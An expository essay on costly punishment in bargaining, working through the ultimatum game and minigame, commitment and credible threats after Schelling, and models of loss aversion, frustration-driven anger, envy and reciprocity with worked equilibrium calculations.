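# Costly punishment in bargaining: agents that lose utility when they receive less than expected

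## Why does refusing a low offer look irrational?

In bargaining, costly punishment is an act that lowers both the opponent's payoff and the punisher's own material payoff. A common example is walking away from a poor but still profitable deal. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines a town with one used car for sale and one interested buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of gain. Any price from $5,001 to $7,999 leaves both better off than no sale, and the price only determines how they split the gain. If the buyer seems too stubborn to ever pay more than $5,300, the seller can accept $300, a tenth of the gain, or keep the car and get none of it.

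Refusing the $5,300 offer for the car costs the seller $300 and the buyer $2,700. Judged as a single act, the refusal looks irrational because the seller gets nothing for the lost $300. But buyers who know that a seller refuses low offers may never offer as little as $5,300. Game theorists and decision theorists have argued for decades about whether a rational seller should be guided by the immediate loss or by the effect of being known to refuse.

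### The ultimatum game

In a real sale, the buyer and seller could haggle, and a refusal today might earn the seller a reputation in town. The ultimatum game removes both complications because it is played once, with a single offer. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum, say $10. If the other player, the responder, accepts, each gets the proposed share. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A price of $5,300 for the car corresponds to a proposer who keeps $9 and offers $1. Yudkowsky thinks the game fits some bargaining even better than it fits the car sale, such as a wage dispute in which a union can shut the company down and there are no competing offers.

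Two possible offers are enough for most of the reasoning. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) study this simpler game, called the ultimatum minigame, in *Learning To Be Imperfect*. The fair offer gives each player 2, and the responder always accepts it. The greedy offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if she accepts. If she refuses, both get nothing. The table lists the proposer's payoff first.

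| | Responder would accept a greedy offer | Responder would refuse a greedy offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer makes the fair offer** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Proposer makes the greedy offer** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

These numbers are material payoffs, meaning the money or goods each player receives. Utility is broader and measures how much a player wants an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. When the outcome is uncertain, expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For now, we assume that utility equals material payoff, so both players care only about the money. This assumption matters because a responder who enjoys seeing a greedy proposer get nothing may gain more utility by refusing a low offer than by accepting it.

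### Two equilibria, one of them suspect

A policy is a complete plan for what an agent does in each situation it might face; game theorists usually call it a "strategy". The responder's policy in the minigame has to cover the greedy offer even if that offer never comes. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the player a higher expected payoff, given what the opponent does. When every player's policy is a best response to the others', the policies form a Nash equilibrium. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) gives the usual reason for studying Nash equilibria. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, which would make the prediction wrong.

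The minigame has an obvious equilibrium in which the proposer makes a greedy offer and the responder accepts it. He gets 3 instead of the 2 he would get from a fair offer, and she gets 1, which is more than the 0 she would get by refusing.

There is another Nash equilibrium, in which the proposer makes the fair offer and the responder's policy is to refuse a greedy one. He has no reason to switch to a greedy offer, because he would get 0 instead of 2. She has no reason to change her policy either, because he doesn't make a greedy offer and she gets 2 whatever she would do with one.

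The responder can deter greedy offers without refusing every one. If she would accept a greedy offer with probability *y*, the proposer gets 3*y* on average by making one, and 2 for certain by making a fair offer. He gains nothing by making the greedy offer as long as *y* is at most 2/3. Every such *y*, paired with a fair offer, is a Nash equilibrium.

Allowing more possible offers creates more equilibria. Gale and colleagues also analyse a game in which the proposer divides 40 units and must offer a whole number of at least 1, while the responder sets the minimum she will accept. If her minimum is 17, his best response is to offer 17, and given that offer, she can't gain by changing her minimum. The same is true of every number from 1 to 40, so there are forty such equilibria, including one in which the proposer hands over everything. Nash equilibrium alone is therefore of very little use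 in predicting how the players will divide the money.

Backward induction rules out every equilibrium of the minigame except the one with payoffs of 3 and 1. The method is to start at the last decision in the game, find what the player there would do, and work back to the beginning, assuming that earlier players foresee that choice. In the minigame, the last decision belongs to a responder facing a greedy offer. She accepts, because accepting gives her 1 and refusing gives her 0. The proposer foresees this and makes the greedy offer, since it gives him 3 and a fair offer would give him 2.

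Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, apply the same reasoning to a game with 4 euros to divide in whole euros. Each possible proposal starts a subgame, the part of the game that remains after the proposal is made. Only the responder has a choice left, and she does better by accepting any positive offer than by rejecting it. She gets nothing from an offer of 0 whether she accepts or rejects it, so two outcomes are possible. Either she accepts everything and the proposer offers 0, or she rejects only 0 and he offers 1. An equilibrium in which she makes her best choice in every subgame is called subgame perfect. The responder gets at most 1 of the 4 euros in any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

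### The problem of credibility

In the fair equilibrium of the minigame, the proposer makes a fair offer because he expects the responder to refuse a greedy one. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium by considering what she would do after a greedy offer, even though he never makes one in it. Refusing would cost her 1, so if she cared only about money, she would accept. Her policy of refusing is therefore not credible. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, which credits the economist Reinhard Selten with excluding such equilibria, describes the threats behind them as often empty.

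The table, whose top row reads 2, 2 in both columns, hides this difficulty because it doesn't show that the responder decides after seeing the offer. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, had argued that any game played over time could be reduced to such a table, with the players choosing whole policies at the same time. Myerson points out that this reduction obscured questions of credibility, and that theorists went back to studying games move by move partly because the economist Thomas Schelling had pressed them on those questions.

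The case for backward induction looks very strong here, because each of the two players moves only once and the proposer need assume only that the responder prefers something to nothing. Gale and colleagues nonetheless doubt that it predicts what people will end up doing. They suppose that players learn by trial and error rather than by reasoning, in large populations where policies that earn more than average spread. A responder who would refuse greedy offers loses money only when she meets one. If nearly all proposers are fair, that almost never happens, so there is almost no pressure on her to change. A little random error among responders can then keep enough refusers in the population to make greedy offers unprofitable and therefore rare.

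In the minigame this works if responders are noisier than proposers by a factor of about 5.8 or more. In calculations for the 40-unit game that started with every policy equally common, proposers settled on offering as much as 9 units, a little over a fifth of the sum, when responders were noisy enough. Gale and colleagues defend this difference in noise by noting that a responder loses little from a mistake over a tiny offer, so she has less reason to avoid it.

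The result depends on what kind of errors responders make. Gale and colleagues assume that erring responders accept and refuse greedy offers equally often. If the proposer's prize for successful greed rises from 3 to 5, a population of responders split evenly between accepting and refusing gives a greedy proposer 2.5 on average. That is more than the 2 he gets by being fair, so the fair equilibrium collapses. Akdeniz and van Veelen raise another difficulty with explaining human refusals this way, which is that people in the laboratory know refusing costs them money and do it to get even. Learning with errors can explain how a habit of refusing survives when it is rarely used, but it gives a responder who receives a greedy offer no reason to refuse it.

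### Commitment

A responder could escape the problem by making the refusal credible beforehand. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) argues that a player can gain by losing the freedom to give in. A commitment is anything that fixes a later choice in advance, such as a contract, a preference or a program. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), an earlier article that became a chapter of the book, says that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

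In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says he will go no higher, because the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 including the forfeit, which is more than the house is worth to him, so his refusal is no longer a bluff. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

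A bet of this kind changes the minigame too. Suppose that before the proposer moves, the responder signs a contract to forfeit 2 if she ever accepts a greedy offer, and the proposer sees it. Accepting a greedy offer would now leave her with −1, while refusing would leave her with 0, so by backward induction she refuses. The proposer foresees this and makes the fair offer, which gives him 2 instead of 0. By making one of her own options worse, the responder ends up with 2 instead of 1, and she never pays the forfeit because the proposer is never greedy. Akdeniz and van Veelen likewise describe the purpose of commitment as altering the course of backward induction.

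The player who receives the offer commits herself to a response rather than a fixed act, a distinction Schelling draws. An ordinary commitment, such as a house buyer's final price, gives a player the advantage of moving first. A player who has to move second needs to fix in advance how she will react to each thing the other might do, which Schelling calls a threat. She gains nothing by carrying it out. All the benefit comes from the other player's belief that she would, so Schelling observes that being more certain to carry out the threat makes her less likely to have to.

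Commitments can fail in several ways. The other player may not know about them. He may have committed himself first, or both may do so at once and lose a deal they both wanted. A commitment made by contract can also be undone. In Schelling's house example, the seller could pay the holder of the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling also mentions in passing that the bet fails if the seller is so enraged that he refuses to sell out of spite, so a buyer who expected that reaction would not make the bet.

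Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that a responder could commit herself to refusing a low offer by actually preferring to walk away with nothing, provided that the proposer gets nothing too. This spite is itself the commitment, so there is no third party to buy off. Schelling considers a negotiator who only pretends to want revenge that badly, and remarks that pretending is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful.

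### Disposition, act and behaviour

Whether refusing is rational involves at least three questions. One is whether a responder benefits from being disposed to refuse before any offer arrives. In the minigame she does if the proposer knows about the disposition, because she then gets 2 instead of 1. Another is whether refusing is the best act once the greedy offer is on the table. It isn't, because accepting brings 1, refusing brings 0, and refusing can't turn the greedy offer into a fair one. Akdeniz and van Veelen, who measure success in evolutionary fitness, accept both answers without contradiction. Unselfish behaviour lowers an individual's fitness, but being committed to it can raise fitness because others treat the committed individual differently.

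In experiments, people often refuse low offers. How often they refuse does not show whether they gain by it, or whether they are thinking about gain at all. Gale and colleagues suspect that many early refusals in the laboratory come from rules of thumb that people bring from ordinary life, where turning down a take-it-or-leave-it price may protect a reputation for toughness or just mean trying another shop. An anonymous game played once offers neither benefit, but people may still follow the rule there.

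Finding the best act takes more than subtracting 0 from 1, because an agent must work out what would happen if it did each act. Philosophers disagree about how to do this when somebody else has already predicted the choice, as a proposer does when he guesses which offers the responder will take. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best, given what it now knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts this causal dependence with merely evidential dependence. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome, given what it now knows. Under logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes functional and updateless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts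 that output.

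## How can disappointment make an agent punish, and does it gain by it?

A responder who would rather have nothing than accept a greedy offer can credibly threaten to refuse it without a contract. Disappointment might give her that preference. She expects some material payoff before the offer arrives, and an offer below it feels like a loss. But refusing would leave her even further below what she expected, so disappointment alone doesn't explain why someone who hates losses would refuse.

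### Disliking a shortfall

Suppose the responder's utility is

*x* − λ · max(0, *e* − *x*)

where *x* is the money she ends up with, *e* is her expectation, and λ is how much she dislikes each dollar of shortfall. Economists call her loss averse if λ is above 0, because a dollar lost then matters more to her than a dollar gained.

If she refuses, *x* is 0 and her utility is −λ*e*. If she accepts an offer below her expectation, her utility is (1 + λ)*x* − λ*e*. Accepting is better by (1 + λ)*x*, which is positive for any positive offer. For example, if she expected $5 and λ is 4, her utility is −15 if she accepts $1 and −20 if she refuses. Loss aversion makes her more eager to accept than someone who cares only about money, because each dollar she takes also reduces her shortfall by a dollar.

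The answer changes if she feels the loss only when she accepts a poor deal, so that walking away gives her 0. She then refuses whenever (1 + λ)*x* − λ*e* is negative, that is, when the offer is below λ*e*/(1 + λ). If she expects $5, she refuses offers below $2.50 when λ is 1 and below $4 when λ is 4. The threshold stays below the $5 she expected however large λ gets.

She might feel this way because agreeing to a bad deal is humiliating and walking away isn't. But this is an extra assumption about her feelings, and it produces all of the refusals.

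*A Resource-Rational Process Model of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game* (Nobandegani, Destais and Shultz, 2020) makes an assumption of this kind. The responder uses very few mental samples to estimate the average difference between the utility of the offer and the utility of what she expected, and accepts if the estimate is positive. Nobandegani and colleagues conclude that refusing low offers can come from purely self-interested maximisation of expected utility. But their rule subtracts the utility of her expectation only from the value of accepting and counts refusing as 0, although she can't get what she expected by refusing either. If the rule subtracted the same amount from both choices, she would accept every positive offer, because any offer is worth more to her than nothing. The model may still describe how people decide, but it doesn't show that refusing serves their interest in money.

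A similar preference can make both sides worse off when they bargain for longer. In the alternating-offers game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Each refusal delays agreement, which makes the pie worth less to them. If both care only about their share, they agree at once, and two equally patient players split the pie almost evenly when each delay reduces its value only slightly. *Bargaining with history-dependent preferences* (Li, 2007) keeps this game but assumes that players would rather never agree than accept a deal worth less to them than an offer they turned down earlier, after allowing for the delay.

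Turning down an offer works as a commitment because it raises the minimum that the player will accept later. It also gives the other side a reason to hold back, because a generous offer, once refused, becomes the new minimum. Li finds that the players make gradual concessions, and that more patient players take longer to agree. As they become extremely patient, the division approaches the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal, but they waste a lot of time reaching it. An earlier version, Li (2004), puts the loss from this delay at half the value of what they are dividing. Two identical players would therefore each get about a quarter of the original value, whereas players who cared only about money would each get about half. *Bargaining with reference dependent preferences* also finds gradual concessions and delay when past offers shape what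 bargainers count as a loss, and some of this waste may remain even when waiting one more round barely reduces the value of a deal.

### From frustration to hostility

Unlike the bargainers discussed so far, the disappointed player in Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith's *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games* (2019) wants the other player to have less, which gives her a reason to punish. The idea comes from psychologists, who have long argued that frustration leads to aggression.

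They define a player's frustration as

max(0, payoff first expected − best payoff still obtainable)

where both payoffs are averages of material payoffs, calculated from the player's own beliefs. Those beliefs include a plan, meaning what she expects herself to do. When she has to move, she chooses the action with the highest value of

own payoff − θ · blame · other player's payoff

Here θ is her anger sensitivity, or how strongly frustration makes her want to reduce the other player's payoff. Blame is how much of her frustration she holds against the other player, so it can't exceed her frustration. With several other players, she subtracts one such term for each. If θ or blame is 0, she maximises her own material payoff.

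Her frustration is fixed by the time she chooses, so neither refusing nor accepting reduces it. Frustration makes her put a negative weight on the other player's payoff, so refusing attracts her because it lowers his payoff. Battigalli and colleagues leave out how unpleasant frustration is, so their players never act to avoid being frustrated later. They admit that this exaggerates one side of anger, since people may well avoid situations likely to disappoint them.

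Frustration is defined by comparing the payoff an agent expected with the best payoff she can still get, not the one she now plans to get. Suppose Ann can end a game at once, which gives her and Bob 1 each, or let Bob choose between 2 each and 0 each. Bob expects Ann to end the game and plans to choose 0 each if she doesn't. If she lets him choose, he isn't frustrated, because he can still get 2, so he chooses 2 each. If frustration were instead the drop from the 1 he expected to the 0 he planned to get, he could be angry enough at Ann to carry out his plan.

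### Three kinds of anger

A frustrated player may blame others in different ways, and Battigalli and colleagues model three of them.

Under *simple anger*, blame equals frustration and falls on everyone in the game, including people who did nothing. For example, Andy is a handyman working beside his apprentice Bob, who makes no choices in the game. On a good day both get 2. On a bad day Andy hits his thumb with a hammer. He can then leave Bob alone, so that Andy gets 1 and Bob gets 2, or take it out on Bob, so that both get 0. If one day in ten is bad, Andy is certain to take it out on Bob when his θ is above 0.625.

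Under *anger from blaming behaviour*, a player asks how much more she could have expected if the other player had acted differently. She blames him for the difference, up to the amount of her frustration. Andy can't blame Bob for anything in this sense, so he doesn't punish Bob, however large Andy's θ is.

Under *anger from blaming intentions*, she judges the other player by his intentions, comparing the most he thought he could give her with what he planned to give her on average. Suppose she was sure of a fair offer in the minigame but receives the greedy one. Her frustration is 1, because she expected 2 and can now get at most 1. If she believes that he planned to be greedy with probability *p* and thought she would accept with probability *q*, her blame is *p*(2 − *q*) or 1, whichever is smaller. If she believes that he planned to be greedy only a quarter of the time and was sure she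 would accept, her blame is just 1/4, because she thinks he probably meant to be fair.

### An angry responder in the minigame

In the minigame, the proposer can offer 2 each or keep 3 and offer 1. Let *g* be the probability that the responder gave to a greedy offer before it came, and *y* the probability with which she planned to accept one. She expected 2(1 − *g*) + *gy*. After a greedy offer, the best she can still get is 1, so her frustration is

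max(0, 2(1 − *g*) + *gy* − 1)

With simple anger, accepting is worth 1 − (3θ × her frustration), because it gives her 1 and him 3. Refusing is worth 0, since both get nothing, so she is willing to refuse if 3θ × her frustration is at least 1. The less she expected a greedy offer, the more willing she is to refuse it. If she gave greedy offers some chance, she is also more willing to refuse one when she had planned to accept it than when she had planned to refuse, because planning to accept led her to expect more money.

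To predict what the players will do, we need an equilibrium that includes their beliefs. Battigalli and colleagues use *sequential equilibrium*, in which each player chooses a best action wherever they might have to move and has correct beliefs about the others' plans. A player who sees a move she thought wouldn't happen treats it as a mistake and keeps her beliefs about the other player's plan.

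If the responder is sure she will get a fair offer, a greedy one gives her a frustration of 1. She would refuse it if θ is at least 1/3. The proposer foresees this and makes the fair offer she expected, so she gets 2 without having to punish him. Her anger makes her threat to refuse credible, which it would not be if she cared only about money.

If the responder is sure of a greedy offer and plans to accept it, she expects a payoff of 1. The greedy offer gives her that, so she isn't frustrated and accepts it, however large θ is. The proposer foresees this and makes the greedy offer. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria when θ is at least 1/3, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect. A high θ doesn't benefit a responder who has learned to expect little.

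There is no equilibrium in which the proposer is always greedy and the responder always refuses. The responder would expect 0, so an offer of 1 wouldn't frustrate her and she would accept it.

There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. The proposer is willing to mix only if the responder accepts greedy offers with probability 2/3, where both offers earn him the same on average. Her frustration after a greedy offer is then 1 − 4*g*/3. She is willing to mix only if accepting and refusing are equally good, so 3θ(1 − 4*g*/3) must equal 1. This gives

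*g* = 3/4 − 1/(4θ)

for the probability of a greedy offer. Her average payoff is 2(1 − *g*) + 2*g*/3, which works out at 1 + 1/(3θ).

| Anger sensitivity θ | Probability of a greedy offer | Responder's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 7/6 |
| very large | close to 3/4 | close to 1 |

More anger makes the responder worse off here. An angrier responder needs less frustration to be indifferent between accepting and refusing. She must therefore expect less, and since expectations are correct in equilibrium, she must get greedy offers more often. The proposer earns 2 on average whatever θ is, so the responder bears the whole loss from her refusals.

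The results so far hold for simple anger and for anger from blaming behaviour, which coincide with only these two players. If anger comes from blaming intentions, the fair outcome is no longer an equilibrium. The responder would be certain that the proposer planned to be fair, so she would take a greedy offer for a slip, not blame him, and accept. The proposer could then be greedy without being punished. This result depends on the rule that players never revise their beliefs about each other's plans. Battigalli and colleagues find the rule questionable. If the responder could conclude from a greedy offer that the proposer meant it, she might still deter him.

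A responder who blames intentions can deter some greedy offers when the proposer randomises. If θ is above 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer makes greedy offers with probability 1/(4θ), so a responder with a higher θ gets fewer of them. At θ = 1 the probability is 1/4 and she averages 5/3, compared with 4/3 in the mixed equilibrium above. Because greedy offers are rare in this equilibrium, the proposer mostly meant well, and she blames him only a little when he makes one. The higher her θ, the less blame it takes to make her indifferent between accepting and refusing.

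### When anger pays

Battigalli and colleagues prove more general results for leader-follower games, such as the ultimatum game. In these games, a leader moves once, a follower sees the move and responds, and there are no chance events or other players. They assume that a player's different moves always give that player different material payoffs, and that the leader knows how prone to anger the follower is. The selfish outcome is the result of backward induction when both players care only about money. In the minigame, this is a greedy offer that the responder accepts.

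In every equilibrium of such a game, the angry follower earns at least as much money on average as she would in the selfish outcome. The leader moves before anything has frustrated him, so he maximises his own money. If he is certain to make the move he would make against a selfish follower, she expects it, isn't frustrated, and replies as a selfish follower would, so she earns the same amount.

If he sometimes makes a different move, he must expect her to punish the selfish move at least some of the time. She punishes only when she is frustrated, which means she had expected more than the best payoff she could get after the selfish move. That payoff is what a selfish follower earns. Her expectations are correct in equilibrium, so in this case she earns more on average than a selfish follower.

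The proof assumes that both players are right about each other. If the responder expects a fair offer and the proposer wrongly thinks she is selfish, he makes a greedy offer, she refuses, and she ends up with 0 instead of 1. Even with correct beliefs, the result shows only that she won't lose money by being angry. The selfish outcome is always among the equilibria, as it was in the minigame.

To earn more than a selfish follower without either player randomising, she needs what Battigalli and colleagues call a threat. They define it using material payoffs alone, as a policy of the follower's that meets two conditions:

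- If the leader makes his selfish move, the policy leaves him with less than he gets in the selfish outcome.
- If the leader makes his best response to the policy, the follower takes her most profitable reply and gets more than in the selfish outcome.

Refusing greedy offers is a threat in this sense. It leaves a greedy proposer with 0 instead of 3, so his best response is a fair offer, which gives the responder 2 instead of 1. If the follower has a threat and θ is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which her policy is a threat, the leader gives up his selfish move, and she earns strictly more. This holds for simple anger and anger from blaming behaviour. It fails for anger from blaming intentions, because the follower would again interpret the selfish move as a mistake.

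If the follower has no threat, every equilibrium without randomising gives the selfish outcome, however angry she may be. In the trust game, for example, an investor can send money to a trustee. The money grows on the way, and the trustee decides how much to return. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so the investor sends nothing. The investor would send money only if the trustee were willing to return some, but anger can only make her want him to have less. She also has no way to punish him for sending nothing.

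Her θ must reach a certain minimum for deterrence to work. If the leader makes his selfish move anyway, she must prefer punishing him to taking her most profitable reply. The proof gives the minimum as

cost of punishing / (frustration × harm to the leader)

In the minigame, the responder loses 1 by refusing, her frustration is 1, and the proposer loses 3, so the minimum is 1/3. If the fair offer gave her 3 instead of 2, her frustration would double and the minimum would fall to 1/6. If a greedy proposer stood to get 5 instead of 3, the minimum would be 1/5. A greedy offer that gave her 1.5 instead of 1 would be much harder to deter, because she would lose more by refusing it and be less frustrated by it. The minimum would rise to 1.

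The formula also makes anger depend on the size of the stakes. If every payoff in the minigame is ten times larger, punishing costs ten times as much, but frustration and harm are also each ten times larger, so the minimum θ for punishing falls from 1/3 to 1/30. A person with a fixed θ is therefore more willing to refuse a quarter of a large sum than a quarter of a small one, if she expected half in both cases. This means that a value of θ tells us little unless we know the unit in which payoffs are measured. A different formula for anger could remove this effect.

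Battigalli and colleagues leave open whether a rational person who could change her θ, perhaps by taking an anger management class, would want to raise it or lower it. In the minigame, the answer depends on the equilibrium. If everybody expects fair offers, she would want θ to be at least 1/3 and would gain nothing from going higher. If everybody expects greedy offers, θ makes no difference. In the mixed equilibrium with simple anger, she would want θ to be as low as possible while staying above 1/3.

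### More than two players

With more players, anger can cost somebody money. In another of Battigalli and colleagues' examples, Ann chooses left or right. If she goes left, Bob can accept or refuse a division that gives Ann 7, Bob 1 and Darryl 3. If she goes right, Darryl can accept or refuse a division that gives Ann 6, Bob 2 and Darryl 2. A refusal by either leaves all three with nothing. When everybody is selfish, Ann goes left, Bob accepts, and Darryl gets 3.

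Suppose instead that Bob expects Ann to go right and give him 2. If she goes left, his frustration is 1, and he refuses if his θ is high enough. With anger from blaming behaviour, a θ of 1/7 is enough, because he loses 1 by refusing and Ann loses 7. Ann goes right to avoid a refusal, and Darryl gets 2 instead of 3. Bob's anger causes this loss by moving Ann away from the choice that was best for Darryl, and it can happen whatever Darryl's own anger sensitivity is. So an angry follower in this game can end up with less than if everybody had been selfish, which is impossible with only one follower.

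A bystander can also weaken the angry player's own position. Suppose the minigame includes Darryl, who makes no choices. After a greedy offer, Bob can now also accept in a way that gives him the same 1 but costs Darryl more than 3. Under simple anger, a frustrated Bob wants everyone else to have less, so he prefers this option to refusing because it does a lot of harm and he keeps his money. Ann then has no reason to fear a refusal, so she can be greedy. If Bob blames behaviour, his anger is aimed at Ann and not at Darryl, so he may still refuse. That threat deters Ann, and the fair equilibrium survives.

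### Loss aversion without hostility

Bargainers who are loss averse but not hostile usually do worse as a result. In *Loss Aversion and Bargaining*, Shalev (1997) studies two players who evaluate an agreement with the shortfall formula above, each with their own coefficient λ. In his main model, they also feel the loss if bargaining breaks down, so a more loss-averse player fears breakdown more and concedes more to avoid it.

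Shalev's bargaining solution can give players the split they expect, but only within a range. Suppose two players are dividing a pie of size 1 and each has a loss aversion λ of 1. If both expect the first player to get 60% and the second 40%, the solution gives them that split. The same is true whenever they both expect the first player to get between a third and two thirds. If her λ rises to 4, the bottom of the range drops to a sixth and the top stays the same, so becoming more loss averse only adds outcomes that are worse for her than those already in the range.

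Shalev narrows the range to a single division by supposing that each bargainer can influence what the other expects, for instance by looking confident. In only one of these divisions does neither player have anything to gain by doing so. In it the first player gets

(1 + λ₂) / (2 + λ₁ + λ₂)

where λ₁ is her own coefficient and λ₂ is her opponent's. If neither player is loss averse, each gets half. If her λ is 1 and her opponent's is 0, she gets a third, and if hers is 4, she gets a sixth. When both are equally loss averse they split the pie evenly again, so what hurts her is being more loss averse than her opponent.

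Shalev gets the same division from the alternating-offers game when each refusal shrinks the pie by a tiny amount. The players compare an agreement with what it would have been worth one round earlier, so they feel the shrinkage as a loss. A player with a λ of 1 treats a pie that shrinks by 1% a round as if it shrank by 2%. Loss aversion therefore works like impatience, which weakens a player's bargaining position in this game.

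Shalev notes that it would be more natural for a player to feel a loss when she accepts less than she turned down earlier. His treatment of the alternating-offers game avoids this because every refused offer would then change what comes later, which would make the game much harder to solve. Driesen, Perea and Peters (2012), in *Alternating offers bargaining with loss aversion*, solve a version in which each player measures losses from the highest offer they have turned down. Loss aversion is still a disadvantage in the equilibrium they find, where a player's bargaining power falls with their own loss aversion and rises with the opponent's.

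Loss aversion can help a bargainer if refusing an offer makes the loss go away. In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues suppose that each player contributes part of the pie and feels a loss if they get a smaller share than they contributed. The loss shrinks in proportion to the pie and disappears if they never agree. A player can also refuse a poor offer and make a counteroffer that reduces her loss. The other player anticipates this and offers her more at the start.

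Suppose that one player contributed three quarters of the pie, both players have a λ of 1, and refusals cost almost nothing. She gets about 69% of the pie, but would get half without loss aversion. The other player gets 31%, which is more than he contributed, so he feels no loss, and the extra 19 percentage points come from her own loss aversion. In a laboratory test, Brekke and colleagues found only part of this pattern: proposers got a larger share when they had contributed more than the other side, but responders didn't.

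As in the shortfall calculation, the outcome depends on whether refusing brings the loss or avoids it. In Shalev's model refusing brings the loss, so the loss-averse player gives in, but in the contributions model refusing helps her avoid it, so she can hold out. Neither player wants to harm the other in either model.

### Other motives for refusing

A responder might also refuse an offer because she dislikes having less than the proposer. In the best-known version of this idea, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player's utility is her own payoff minus α for each dollar the other player is ahead and β for each dollar she is ahead. Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, shows that when the two divide a sum *A*, the responder accepts an offer only if it is above α*A*/(1 + 2α). With $10 to divide and an α of 1, she refuses anything below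 about $3.33.

In the minigame, accepting the greedy offer leaves her 2 behind the proposer, so she refuses if α is above 1/2, whatever she expected. If the proposer knows her α, the fair offer is the only equilibrium, and she gets 2. Envy is a more dependable commitment than anger in this game, because low expectations don't weaken it. Something similar may hold in longer bargaining. Kohler (2012) finds in *Envy can promote more equal division in alternating-offer bargaining* that envious bargainers still agree in the first period and that envy can make their shares more equal.

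But inequality aversion depends only on the players' final payoffs, so Battigalli and colleagues object that it can't explain why a responder would care about what the proposer could have offered instead. In their model, a more generous alternative raises her expectation and makes her more willing to refuse the same greedy offer. Rotemberg objects to how Fehr and Schmidt explain the many even splits in experiments. A selfish proposer who knows the responder's α will offer just enough for her to accept, which is less than half unless α is infinite, so they suppose that some proposers have a β above 1/2. But these proposers would also give away half when the other player has no power to refuse, and people do that less often.

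In models of reciprocity, players want to be kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who aren't. Like anger, this can lead a responder to refuse a greedy offer because the proposer could have made a fairer one. Battigalli and colleagues point out that a proposer may also expect the responder to refuse, regard this as unkind, and make a greedy offer to punish her. She then refuses, as he predicted, and both get nothing. Anger can't produce this outcome because the proposer moves first and has nothing to be frustrated about yet. A reciprocal responder can therefore end up with less than a selfish one even when both players understand each other perfectly.

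Rotemberg also ties anger to expectations, but to expectations about the other player's character. His players are normally slightly altruistic, so each puts a small positive weight on the other's payoff, and each requires a minimum level of altruism from the other. Rotemberg compares a player to a statistician who starts from the hypothesis that the other is altruistic enough. If the other acts selfishly enough for the player to reject this hypothesis, the weight suddenly turns negative. For the ultimatum game, Rotemberg sets the angry weight at −1, so an angry responder will give up as much as a dollar to take a dollar from the proposer. She then refuses any offer below half and is indifferent about an even split, which Rotemberg assumes she accepts.

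Responders in this model differ in how much altruism they require of the proposer, and the proposer doesn't know how much a given responder requires. A higher offer is evidence of greater altruism, so it angers fewer responders. In one calculation, the weight a responder requires the proposer to put on another's payoff is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and the proposer offers whole dollars out of $10. About 88% of responders accept $4, and all of them accept $5. A proposer with little altruism may offer $4 or less because he keeps more if the responder accepts.

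If proposers were exactly as altruistic as responders require, only about 12% of them would offer an even split in this example. The experiments Rotemberg cites found that 28% to 50% did. He thinks the gap could close if altruistic people demand less altruism than they have themselves. Some proposers in experiments also make low offers that earn them less on average than an even split would, and he explains this by supposing they enjoy the gamble.

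The two theories of anger differ on how a responder reacts once she has learned to expect greedy offers. In Battigalli and colleagues' theory, a greedy offer no longer frustrates her, so she accepts it. In Rotemberg's, she refuses it even if she expected it, because it still shows her that the proposer is more selfish than she will tolerate. Repeated greedy offers alone don't lower her minimum standard, so proposers can't use them to make her less willing to punish.

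## How much must be destroyed to deter an unfair offer?

In the minigame, refusing just over a third of greedy offers deters them as well as refusing all of them, if the proposer knows the odds of refusal and cares only about his average payoff. The same reasoning gives the least punishment that deters any other unfair offer.

### The least refusal that deters

Let the sum be 1 and let *s* be the responder's fair share, the amount she treats as her due. A fair offer leaves the proposer with 1 − *s*. If he offers her *d* less than her fair share, he keeps 1 − *s* + *d* when she accepts and nothing when she refuses. He does worse on average than by being fair if she accepts with a probability below

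(1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* + *d*)

So she must refuse with a probability slightly above

*d* / (1 − *s* + *d*)

A refusal destroys the whole sum, so the probability that the responder refuses an unfair offer is also the average fraction of the sum that the players lose when the proposer makes one.

If the responder's fair share is half, she must refuse an offer that is 0.01 short about 2% of the time to deter it. She must refuse 17% of the time if the offer is 0.1 short and 44% if it is 0.4 short. A small chance of refusal deters a small shortfall because the proposer would be risking his whole share to gain a little.

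To deter the same shortfall, the responder must refuse more often if her fair share is larger. Suppose her fair share is 0.8. By offering 0.1 less, the proposer raises his own share from 0.2 to 0.3, so she must refuse a third of the time to deter him. If her fair share is 0.2, offering 0.1 less raises his share only from 0.8 to 0.9, so refusing one time in nine is enough.

Schelling derives the same limit for threats in general. To deter someone, the chance of punishment must be at least his gain from defying the threat unpunished, divided by the sum of that gain and his loss if punished. In the ultimatum game, the proposer's gain is *d* and his loss is the 1 − *s* he would have kept by making a fair offer.

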